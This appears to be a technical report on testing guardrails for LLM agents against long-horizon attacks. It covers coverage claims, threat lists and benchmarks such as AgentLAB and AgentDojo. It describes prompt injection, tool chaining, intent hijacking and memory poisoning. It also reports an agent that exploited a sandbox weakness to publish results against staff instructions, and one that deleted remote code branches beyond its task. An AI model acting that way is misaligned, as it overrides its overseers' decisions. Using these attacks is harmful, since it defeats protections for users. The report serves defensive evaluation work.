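# Testing guardrail frameworks against long-horizon threats: what a claim of broad coverage requires

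## Guardrails, long-horizon threats and claims of coverage

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, run code or fill in a web form, and it keeps acting until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A guardrail framework is software around an agent that inspects its inputs, actions or history and can block an action before it takes effect. Early guardrails mostly checked single messages. Researchers have since turned to long-horizon threats, whose harm becomes visible only across several steps or sessions, and some now present their guardrails as a defence against many such threats. Whether the evidence supports such a claim depends on exactly what is being claimed.

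### How an agent runs and where a guardrail sits

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use a notation that fits most agents. A run starts with the user's instruction, q₀. At each turn t the agent chooses an action aₜ, usually a tool call such as a file search. The environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a list of matching files, and the user may add a further instruction qₜ. The full record of instructions, actions and observations is the trajectory, and τₜ₋₁ stands for the part of it that exists before turn t. The guardrail comes in between the choice of an action and its execution. In general form it is a judge J that takes the proposed action, given the trajectory so far, and returns a decision:

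dₜ = J(aₜ | τₜ₋₁), where dₜ is either *approve* or *reject*.

If the judge approves, the tool call runs. If it rejects, the framework blocks the call and reports a reason.

If a judge rereads the whole trajectory at every turn, the total amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of turns, so checking a run ten times as long takes roughly a hundred times as much reading. The alternative is J(aₜ | sₜ₋₁), where sₜ₋₁ covers only the latest action, observation and instruction. The amount of reading then grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the judge can't see anything older. Some frameworks, including Wang and colleagues' own ShadowMem, compromise by giving the judge a running summary.

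The judge is often a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes as an auxiliary safety model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model. Guard models such as Llama Guard read one prompt or one response. Newer ones read entire trajectories, but this does not necessarily make them better at judging an action when it has to be allowed or blocked. *StepGuard* (2026) compares several guard models, including AgentDoG, which its developers trained on full agent trajectories. One version of AgentDoG scored higher than the general-purpose model it was built on at classifying whole runs, but lower at classifying single actions, which a framework must do in order to block them.

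Guardrails also differ in what they count as "the history." Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-part guardrail for the company's coding agent. A probe scans tool outputs, such as web pages and files, and attaches a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate classifier checks the riskier tool calls before they run. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's past tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose because it might contain a persuasive excuse, and the tool outputs because they might contain planted text. As a result, the classifier cannot always tell where something came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the number came from a query or was made up.

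### A harm that no single step contains

Suppose an office agent receives three requests in a row. It finds a strategy document, looks up a contact at another company, and emails the document to that contact. Wang and colleagues give a similar example. Each action is routine office work, so a judge that examines each call separately has no obvious reason to stop any of them.

The facts that make the sequence harmful appear at different steps. The file search shows that the document is confidential, and the later contact lookup shows that the recipient works for a possible competitor. When the agent then proposes to send the email, a judge with access to only the latest step can see the recipient's employer but not the confidentiality marking. A judge with access to the full trajectory can connect the two.

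Even the full history may not show whether the email is harmful. If the two companies have signed a partnership agreement, the same three steps are ordinary work, but the agreement may not appear anywhere in the trajectory. So a guardrail that reads the whole trajectory can still block a legitimate email, or let a harmful one through because the user offered a plausible story.

### Where the harm comes from

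*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-horizon attacks, distinguishes two adversary settings by which part of the trajectory the attacker controls. When the user is the adversary, the attacker writes some of the instructions. The document example belongs here if the person making the three requests wants to leak the file. When the environment is the adversary, an outsider writes some of the observations. For example, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on that page steers the agent towards the confidential file. This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in content that an agent reads. The benchmark covers five attack families, two with a hostile user (intent hijacking and tool chaining) and three with a hostile environment (objective drifting, task injection and memory poisoning).

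Under prompt injection, the user's request is honest, so the judge can check each action against it. When the user is hostile, the request is an unreliable standard from the first message. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence of how a guardrail will perform in the other.

There may also be no attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which staff told an agent to post its results only to Slack. The agent instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to a code repository. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results. According to Anthropic, an agent might do something dangerous because it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an injection hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Only the injection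 requires an outsider. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to tidy up old code branches, and it set about deleting branches on the remote server, which the user may never have intended.

### What testers count

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. On its own it is close to meaningless, because a guardrail that rejects every action gets a perfect score of 0%. Wang and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 0.0% for a version of their guardrail that had not been trained, but its benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the guarded agent still completes, was also 0.0%. Both figures stayed the same when they used a larger model.

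Benign utility has the opposite weakness, since a guardrail that approves everything does not reduce it. The two figures should be reported together, for the same guardrail at the same settings.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that the guardrail wrongly flags, and it depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 5.6% of whole runs for its best detector, a language model that judged coding agents step by step. Runs in its dataset average about 13 steps, so if errors fall independently, 5.6% per run corresponds to roughly 0.45% per step, which is close to Anthropic's rate. Under the same assumption, a rate of 0.4% per action gives a session of 200 checked actions about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. For this reason,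 Anthropic returns a blocked action to the agent, which can try another way, and brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

The rarer a threat is, the larger the share of a detector's alerts that are false. The detector that Felicia and colleagues favoured caught 95.4% of rogue runs, in which the agent departs from its authorised task in a harmful or risky way. Assuming that 8.1% of all runs are rogue, they calculated that about 60% of its alerts would be genuine. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same formula would put the genuine share below 2%, and reviewers would soon stop reading the alerts.

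Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the harmful behaviour and the first alarm. An alarm that sounds after a harmful email has been sent can help an investigator but can't stop the email. Felicia and colleagues subtract the step at which the run turns rogue from the step at which the detector fires, then average over the rogue runs it flags. One of their guardrails, a set of 847 fixed text patterns, flagged 86% of rogue runs but also 77.8% of clean runs. In the rogue runs it flagged, it fired on average five steps before anything had gone wrong.

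*StepShield* treats such premature alarms as errors, while Wang and colleagues call a negative delay an early warning. Each reading suits its own data. In *StepShield* the run is harmless up to a labelled step, so an alarm before that step can only be luck. When a hostile user intends the leak from the first request, though, an alarm at the contact lookup may be right. A negative average delay is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester explains what the agent had done by the time the alarm sounded.

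Designers weigh a guardrail's accuracy against the computing, waiting time and human attention it requires. Anthropic runs its classifier in two stages. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. When a slower check reviewed whatever the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Leaving decisions to people also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests that many people click without reading.

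### A coverage claim in full

A coverage claim is a statement that a guardrail holds across a named range of conditions. Written out, it has six parts:

*For every attack family in F, every attacker within budget B, every environment in E and every horizon up to H, the attack success rate is at most e and benign utility is at least u.*

- F is the list of attack families.
- B is the attack budget: the attempts, turns, computing and feedback available to the attacker, to which a careful tester adds what the attacker knows about the guardrail.
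- E is the set of environments, including the tools, the data and the model that drives the agent.
- H is the longest run, in steps or sessions, to which the claim applies.
- e is the highest attack success rate that the claim allows.
- u is the lowest benign utility that it allows.

The word "every" matters because an average can hide a family against which the guardrail fails completely. Harm without an attacker needs a parallel statement that replaces F with kinds of agent error, drops B, and replaces e with a limit on the share of dangerous actions that get through.

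By contrast, the claim that a guardrail "handles a wide range of long-horizon threats" specifies none of the six parts, so readers can interpret it almost however they like. Wang and colleagues use similar words in their abstract, which describes ShadowMem as "designed to counter a wide range of long-horizon threats". That is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but as a coverage claim it has the same gaps.

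The word "handles" doesn't specify e or u. It could mean that attacks never succeed or that they succeed less often than before. A value for u also needs a baseline. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, an agent with no guardrail completed 62.2% of its legitimate tasks, so a score of 60% with a guardrail would mean almost no loss. In another setting, the unguarded agent completed all of its tasks, so the same score would mean that the guardrail had caused 40% of them to fail.

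The term "long-horizon" does not specify a value for H. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of up to 24 turns and list longer horizons as future work. OpenAI uses the same term for models whose actions may unfold over days or weeks.

The phrase also omits environments, and results can change sharply when only the agent's underlying model changes. Wang and colleagues tested a guardrail called MELON on one set of office and banking tasks. Averaged over five kinds of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and 42.1% when it ran on Llama-3.3. These measurements come from a competitor, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias.

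Jiang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as they allowed more turns. With five turns, task injection against an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded about 80% of the time. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. A guardrail that stops 95% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty tries, so a value of e without a B is little evidence of how well the guardrail resists a patient attacker.

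The remaining phrase, "a wide range", is used in place of F, the list of attack families. Jiang and colleagues' results show how much a guardrail's measured performance depends on that list. With no added guardrail, an agent built on Claude 4.5 resisted every task injection, but 73.3% of tool-chaining attacks succeeded. Adding a safety reminder to the agent's standing instructions reduced the success rate to 6.9% for intent hijacking, but only to 57.9% for tool chaining. Someone who tested only the favourable families could truthfully report excellent figures. Wang and colleagues state that they evaluated two long-horizon attacks and that memory poisoning and goal drifting are outside their scope, so whether they covered a wide range depends on how many long-horizon attacks there are.

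## Threat taxonomies: the list against which coverage is counted

Nobody has a complete count of long-horizon attacks, so a claim of broad coverage is a claim about the share of threats on a particular list, or taxonomy, that a guardrail addresses. That share can vary greatly with the list. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scope of its guardrail framework with three lists from OWASP, a community organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The framework's scope includes 80% of the items on OWASP's list for language-model applications, 60% of those on its list for agentic applications and 47% of those on a longer list of agent threats. These percentages describe only what the framework is meant to detect, not how often it succeeds.

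### The five families in AgentLAB

Two of the five attack families in AgentLAB, the benchmark from Jiang and colleagues, assume a hostile user. In intent hijacking, the user talks the agent, over several turns, into a harmful task it would refuse if asked outright. In tool chaining, the user never mentions the harmful task and requests a series of tool calls that each look harmless. The leak of the strategy document in three requests follows this pattern.

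The other three families assume that an outsider controls something the agent reads. Objective drifting gradually shifts the agent's goal. For example, a user wants a shopping agent to find low prices, but the product descriptions keep promoting a brand until the agent puts that brand first. In task injection, the agent does what the user asked and also carries out a task for the attacker, because planted content supplies intermediate steps that make the second task look like part of the first. In memory poisoning, planted content first enters the agent's long-term memory disguised as a fact about the user. Later, perhaps in another session, the agent retrieves the false memory and treats it as a reason to do something it would otherwise refuse.

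These differences affect which guardrails can help. A judge that compares each action with the user's request has a fair chance of catching task injection. It has less evidence of objective drifting, because the agent is still shopping as requested but doing it badly. In tool chaining, every action matches a request, so the judge detects no mismatch.

### How other lists are built

A longer list of threats is not necessarily a broader one. NSFA ("Not-Secure-For-Agents"), a taxonomy by Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, has three levels: 7 domains, such as the theft of sensitive information, then 28 risks, then 185 variants. The domains are based on confidentiality, integrity and availability, three properties that security engineers try to protect. Five domains cover input, with one for techniques for manipulating an agent and four for the aims an attacker might have. The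 other two cover output that is harmful or leaks information.

None of the 185 variants is a long-horizon threat. The framework reads one message or one response at a time, so the taxonomy includes only risks that a single piece of text can reveal. NSFA has an entry for harmful tasks broken into steps, but all the steps arrive in one message. Li and colleagues list gradual goal hijacking among the threats that their guardrail cannot detect.

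The comparison of NSFA with OWASP's agentic list also shows that a threat counted as covered may still get past a guardrail. Four of the ten items fall outside NSFA, but memory poisoning counts as covered. A guardrail that reads single messages might catch the text that plants a false memory. If it misses that text, the harm comes later, in response to a message that may look ordinary, and the guardrail has no record connecting that message to the earlier text.

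The same team also wrote the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three benchmarks, and acknowledges that this may inflate its results. The largest model's F1 score (which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of threats caught) was 97.0 on the team's own benchmark of user requests and 91.3 on a benchmark adapted from five outside datasets. The team filtered even the outside data by its taxonomy, keeping only samples that matched an NSFA category and were recognisable from a single query. Resource abuse, one of the five input domains, ended up with two samples.

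The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out of a broader process. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors over more than a year. The ten items are:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
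10. rogue agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its entries as a response to incidents and names a real case for six of them. The four entries without a named case include the two about groups of agents, numbers 7 and 8.

The items also differ in kind. Memory poisoning is a method of attack, while a cascading failure is a way for harm to spread, whatever its cause. A single attack that poisons an agent's memory, redirects its goal and misuses a tool involves three of the ten items, so a developer who stopped it could claim progress on 30% of the list.

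MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much larger catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts threats into tactics, which are an adversary's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. One tactic in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is gaining access to an AI model. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A developer can use these labels to report coverage of attacks that have happened separately from coverage of attacks known only from research.

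ATLAS grows quickly. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents, including memory poisoning. The catalogue had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. If a guardrail covered 60 of the original 66, its coverage would have dropped from 91% to 71% that month without any change to its code.

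*A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (Almalki and Masud, 2026) contains the list closest to this report's subject. It divides threats into five groups: attacks on inputs, memory, tools, planning, and communication between agents. Almalki and Masud drew the groups from twenty papers and ran no tests of their own. They rate earlier studies' analysis of long horizons as "limited" or "partial" and their own as "comprehensive", but without tests, "comprehensive" can only refer to the topics they discuss. More usefully, they propose measuring how far an attack spreads through an agent's components and how long it persists, neither of which a list of threat names can capture.

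### Threats that are easy to leave off

The table below shows whether four of these lists include threats that a guardrail built around one agent and one attacker might miss. "No" means that a list has no separate entry for the threat, though a longer document may still discuss it.

| List | Several agents | Harm across sessions | Harm across accounts | Attacks on the guardrail's availability | Overreach without an attacker |
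|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB (Jiang and colleagues) | No | Yes, memory poisoning | No | No | No |
| NSFA (Li and colleagues) | No | Only text that plants a memory | No | Partly, resource abuse | Partly, dangerous output |
| OWASP's agentic list (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | Yes, two items | Yes, memory poisoning | No | No | Yes, rogue agents |
| Long-horizon taxonomy (Almalki and Masud) | Yes | Yes, memory attacks | No | No | No |

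The accounts column is empty. Someone could use one account to find the confidential document and another to send it. A judge that reads every word of each trajectory would still miss the leak, because no single trajectory would contain all of it. OWASP does seem aware of this setting. A summary of its document by the security company Aikido mentions that agents reuse memory across sessions, roles and tenants (separate customers on a shared system).

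Availability matters because an attacker can target the guardrail itself. If the attacker overloads it, the agent must either wait, which stops legitimate work, or continue unchecked. NSFA's resource-abuse domain comes closest to covering this, but it deals with requests that exhaust the agent's service in general.

As for overreach, NSFA can flag a dangerous command in an agent's output whoever prompted it, but only OWASP's list has an entry for agents that go wrong on their own, and readers interpret that entry differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents by their "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Auth0, which sells login software, defines them in its summary as compromised agents. Under Auth0's definition, the list would not cover the overeager agent in Anthropic's log that set about deleting remote code branches.

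ATLAS is harder to put in such a table because its contents change with each release. It has an entry for memory poisoning, which covers harm across sessions, but its tactics describe what an adversary attempts, so overreach without an attacker does not clearly fit any of them. For the other threats, anyone claiming ATLAS coverage has to name the version.

### Merging the lists

An obvious remedy is to combine everyone's lists into one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with nine safety datasets, most of them about chatbots and some about agents, to produce GuardZoo, which has 32,460 samples and 15 unsafe categories. The original datasets often used different names for similar violations, and some had only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers therefore had three language models from different companies relabel every sample using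 the 15 categories, and accepted a label only if all three agreed on both whether the sample was safe or unsafe and which categories applied. The models disagreed on 12,327 samples (38%), which then went to human annotators. Of the samples finally labelled unsafe, 35% belonged to more than one category.

Those disagreements arose among models using the same list. Two developers using different lists are even less likely to mean the same thing when they say they cover, for example, tool misuse. Existing guardrails had a similar problem with GuardZoo. The categories used by one version of Llama Guard 3 did not fit GuardZoo's. Before any extra training, the model told safe samples from unsafe ones 70% of the time, but its average F1 score for naming the right category was 3.9 out of 100.

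Mo and colleagues also argue that a single model has trouble handling many threat domains at once, an effect they call task interference. For instance, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks an agent-safety rule, but a filter trained on hate speech and violence isn't trained to flag this. To test the idea, they trained five small specialist models, one for each domain, and a router that selects which specialists process a given conversation.

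On agent safety, a specialist model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4, while a general model with 8 billion scored 83.1. On non-violent misconduct, however, a general model did slightly better than a specialist of the same size. Averaged over all 15 categories, the best version of the full system scored 71.0 and the best single model 70.5. Agent safety is only one of those categories, so even a large gain there has little effect on the average. GuardZoo therefore provides evidence of task interference in agent safety, but much weaker evidence that it is a general rule. The full system also did better than single models on unfamiliar data, but both held-out datasets consist of chat or moderation samples, so this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar agent threats.

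In another experiment, Mo and colleagues trained single models on one new domain after another, and the models became worse overall at naming categories. A developer who adds an attack family to a guardrail should therefore rerun the tests for the families it already covered.

### How many combinations there are

Even a list that everyone accepted would describe only one aspect of a test. A guardrail might stop memory poisoning in an online shop but miss it in an office mailbox, or stop it within ten turns but not within thirty. A coverage matrix sets out these combinations, with one cell for each attack family, adversary, environment and horizon. AgentLAB has 5 families, 2 adversaries and 28 environments. Suppose we also divide the horizon into four bands, according to the turns that the attacker may use: up to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 20, and more than 20. The number of cells is then:

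5 × 2 × 28 × 4 = 1,120

AgentLAB pairs each family with one adversary and, by default, one turn limit. These limits range from 5 to 20 turns. Even if it ran every family in every environment, it would fill only 5 × 28 = 140 cells, or 12.5% of the matrix. The band above 20 turns would be empty, and AgentLAB's 644 test cases would average fewer than five per filled cell. AgentLAB is large, and a smaller test of two families in three environments, with one adversary per family and one turn limit, would fill 6 cells, or about 0.5%.

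An empty cell is a gap only if it describes a real attack. A hostile user, for example, has little need to smuggle in a second task because they can ask for it directly. But some empty cells describe real attacks. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite research on users who manipulate an agent's memory, whereas AgentLAB's memory poisoning always comes from the environment.

Software testers face a similar problem with products that have many settings, and one of their answers is pairwise testing. Instead of trying every combination, they make sure that every *pair* of values occurs together in at least one test. Take two families (memory poisoning and task injection), two environments (email and browser) and two horizons (short and long). There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair:

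| Test | Family | Environment | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory poisoning | Email | Short |
| 2 | Memory poisoning | Browser | Long |
| 3 | Task injection | Email | Long |
| 4 | Task injection | Browser | Short |

Covering every pair in the full matrix takes 140 tests, one-eighth of the total. Pairing each of the 28 environments with each of the 5 families already requires 140, and a careful choice of adversaries and horizons fits all the other pairs into the same tests. AgentLAB's default settings could also fill 140 cells, but they would include only 5 of the 20 possible pairs of family and horizon, because each family has a single turn limit. Better planning could therefore cover more pairs with the same number of tests, as long as testers can build a plausible attack for each pair.

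Pairwise testing works well when failures depend on one or two factors. The four tests above never combine memory poisoning, email and a long horizon, so a guardrail that fails only when an agent reads a planted email and acts on it many steps later will pass all four. Covering every combination of three values in the full matrix would take at least 28 × 5 × 4 = 560 tests. A single test per cell also can't measure an attack success rate, and a real attacker can look for the weakest cell and attack it repeatedly.

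### Full marks on a list

Security software companies have claimed coverage of threat lists for years. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, describes techniques that attackers use against computer networks. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates known attacker groups and records what each company's product detects. Eleven companies took part in the 2025 round. MITRE states that the evaluations "do not rank vendors", but SecurityWeek reported that several of the companies advertised 100% detection and protection rates in particular categories.

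Forrester, a research firm, has explained why such figures are less informative to buyers than they seem. MITRE bases its tests on well-known attacker groups and publicly available intelligence, so Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* treats detection of these attacks as the minimum for a security product. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* adds that some of the techniques can be harmless. One is opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands, which programmers do all day. A product that raised an alarm every time would have full coverage of that technique but be unbearable to use. Similarly, a guardrail that rejects every action gets a perfect attack success rate of zero because it blocks harmless actions along with attacks.

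The companies also disagree about which tests belong in the denominator. After the 2024 round, Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accused rivals of inventing metrics and of counting tests affected by technical problems as misses instead of excluding them. Cynet sells a competing product, so its post is better evidence that the dispute exists than of who was right. Its own comparison used results from before the companies changed their products' settings during the evaluation, so a product could have one score from before the changes and a different one from after.

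MITRE does not rank participants, but that hasn't settled these arguments and may leave more room for them. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE does not judge which outcomes are better. That leaves marketing departments free to supply their own interpretations. Forrester still considers the tests important, and it welcomed changes such as a more realistic environment and continued checks for false alarms. Guardrail testers could copy those changes, publish the result for every cell, and fix the denominator for coverage before the test begins.

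There is also a good case for keeping the lists. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. For example, because Li and colleagues compared NSFA with OWASP's list item by item, a reader can quickly see that NSFA leaves out cascading failures and communication between agents, rather than having to work that out from 185 variants.

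But a shared list can also turn coverage into a checkbox exercise. Once customers ask for "OWASP coverage", a developer has a reason to do the minimum needed to tick each of the ten items, and no reason to look for other threats. The lists also tend to lag behind incidents. In February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced additions to ATLAS that MITRE had found by studying incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Full marks on the previous version of ATLAS would not have required a test for any of them.

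## Benchmarks with published attacks

A threat list shows which attacks a developer considered. Finding out which of those attacks a guardrail stops requires testing, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that other people can download and run.

### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark has five parts:

- an environment, such as a simulated mailbox, with tools for the agent to use
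- a benign task, which an honest user wants done
- a malicious task, which the attacker wants done
- an attack, meaning the messages or planted text that should lead the agent to the malicious task
- a success check, which decides whether the agent carried out the malicious task

Much current testing is based on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 with 97 benign tasks and 629 security cases. Its four environments are an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants it to send calendar events to an outside server. The attacker puts instructions at an injection point, a place where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of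 an email.

After the run, ordinary code checks the environment for effects such as a sent email or a money transfer, so no language model has to judge the result. In a separate run, AgentDojo gives the agent the malicious task as a normal user request. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack may only mean that the task was too hard.

Testers run the same cases with and without a guardrail. Besides benign utility and the attack success rate, *SecOPD* (2026) reports how often the agent completes the user's task while under attack. That figure and the attack success rate can both be high, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, for example by forwarding a requested summary and also leaking the user's calendar.

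AgentDojo has grown since 2024. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, each pairing a benign task with a malicious one, and 560 of them are in the office workspace. An average over all cases therefore mostly reflects office work. Two teams can also run different tests on the same version. *SecOPD* used all 949 pairs with one attack template, while *Render Before Reading* (2026) used 130 pairs with seven templates each.

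### What later work found wanting in AgentDojo

The most serious complaint about these benchmarks is that their attacks are too weak. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple guardrail in which a language model reads each tool's output and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. On an agent built on GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%, while benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They recommend the filter but take its perfect score as a sign that the field needs harder benchmarks.

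Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in how the tests were built, including bugs and injections that overwrite information the user's task depends on. In those cases, the user's task fails however well a guardrail handles the attack. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, although several of those tools do nothing harmful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame this rule for the 16.3% attack success rate that remained on that benchmark with their filter in place.

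A weak attack can make a poor guardrail look excellent. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter, on an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. But the filter cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and newly generated attacks still succeeded against the filtered agent 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attack had without the filter.

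The wording of the benign task also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* tested an agent built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no guardrail, on the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. AgentDojo's travel environment has no tasks of the most open kind, and its Slack environment has no fully specified ones. A guardrail may therefore seem to protect travel bookings better than Slack messages only because the travel requests were harder to exploit.

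An agent can also avoid an attack by doing very little. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. The researchers read the trajectories and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. For the main tests, they told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Asking before moving money may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the agent recognised a planted instruction.

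*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises benchmark tasks for rarely depending on what the agent discovers along the way, which lets attackers rely on fixed templates. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, tries to fix this. According to *StepGuard*, its tasks are longer and require more planning, and some of its third-party instructions are helpful. A filter that deletes everything resembling an instruction would therefore reduce the agent's utility on this benchmark.

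AgentDojo's tools change the state of the environment, and its success checks are code that reads that state. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling the tools static and citing AgentDojo among earlier benchmarks whose judging methods, such as using a language model as the judge, are open to manipulation. The static part of AgentDojo is its attack template, which stays the same whatever the agent does.

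### AgentLAB's results

AgentLAB, which Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026, draws its 28 environments from four earlier projects, including AgentDojo. Language models run the attack. One plans it, another writes the messages or planted text, and others check the plan and judge the outcome. If the agent resists, the attacking models can revise their approach.

What the attacker can see and do depends on the attack family. In intent hijacking, the attacker sees the agent's replies but not its inner workings. In task injection, the attacker can also see the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning, which someone who plants text on a web page would not normally see. In memory poisoning, the attacker cannot write to the agent's memory directly and has to plant text that the agent will store on its own.

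The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for agents with no added guardrail. The number in brackets is the attacker's turn limit.

| Attack family | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking (7) | 78.1 | 53.3 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| Tool chaining (20) | 96.3 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 73.3 |
| Objective drifting (15) | 92.2 | 67.4 | 79.2 | 73.7 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
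| Task injection (5) | 93.1 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 21.5 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Memory poisoning (12) | 48.0 | 34.6 | 63.3 | 51.3 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
| Mean of the five rows | 81.5 | 66.5 | 78.1 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 28.9 |

Results for one attack family are a poor guide to results for another, and not only for Claude 4.5. Gemini-3 was the second most resistant model to objective drifting and the least resistant to memory poisoning. Tool chaining was the most successful attack family against all six models, but it had the highest turn limit, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra turns.

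Jiang and colleagues report an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the five figures in its column average 60.2%. The other five models' averages are correct. Leaving out task injection gives a mean of 69.85%, so the published figure may have omitted that family by mistake. The project website still showed 69.9% in April 2026, and Jiang and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives no corrected figure. At 69.9%, GPT-5.1 looks more vulnerable than Llama-3.1, but at 60.2% it looks less vulnerable.

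AgentLAB also compares its task injections with the kind of single planted message used in AgentDojo. Against GPT-5.1, the single message succeeded 2.1% of the time and the longer task injection 21.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9%. Neither attack ever succeeded against Claude 4.5, and the longer one was only slightly more successful against Gemini-3. A low attack success rate on a single-message test can therefore hide a substantial weakness, though not always.

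Giving the attacker more turns raised success rates more than giving it more chances to revise its wording. This matters for guardrails because a filter trained to spot suspicious phrases may miss an attack spread across many ordinary-looking steps.

### Defences that work for one family

AgentLAB tests four simple defences. Two are meant to protect against hostile users: a safety reminder in the agent's standing instructions, and Llama Guard, which checks the user's messages. The other two are meant to protect against hostile environments. One repeats the user's request at each step, and the other uses a small classifier to look for malicious instructions in retrieved text. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the agent built on Qwen-3. A dash means that AgentLAB does not test the defence against that family of attacks.

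| Attack family | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard | Repeated request | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 78.1 | 41.4 | 73.3 | – | – |
| Tool chaining | 96.3 | 81.5 | 48.2 | – | – |
| Objective drifting | 92.2 | – | – | 69.0 | 25.3 |
| Task injection | 93.1 | – | – | 95.1 | 6.9 |
| Memory poisoning | 48.0 | – | – | 32.4 | 41.2 |

The injection detector reduced successful task injections by 93% but successful memory poisoning by only 14%. Repeating the user's request was more effective against memory poisoning, but slightly worsened the result for task injection.

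Of the two defences against hostile users, the safety reminder was better than Llama Guard against intent hijacking but worse against tool chaining, on all six models.

The detector probably struggles with memory poisoning partly because of how AgentLAB creates those attacks. The attacker can use a false memory only after another language model rates it as sufficiently covert, so every false memory used has, in effect, already passed a different detector.

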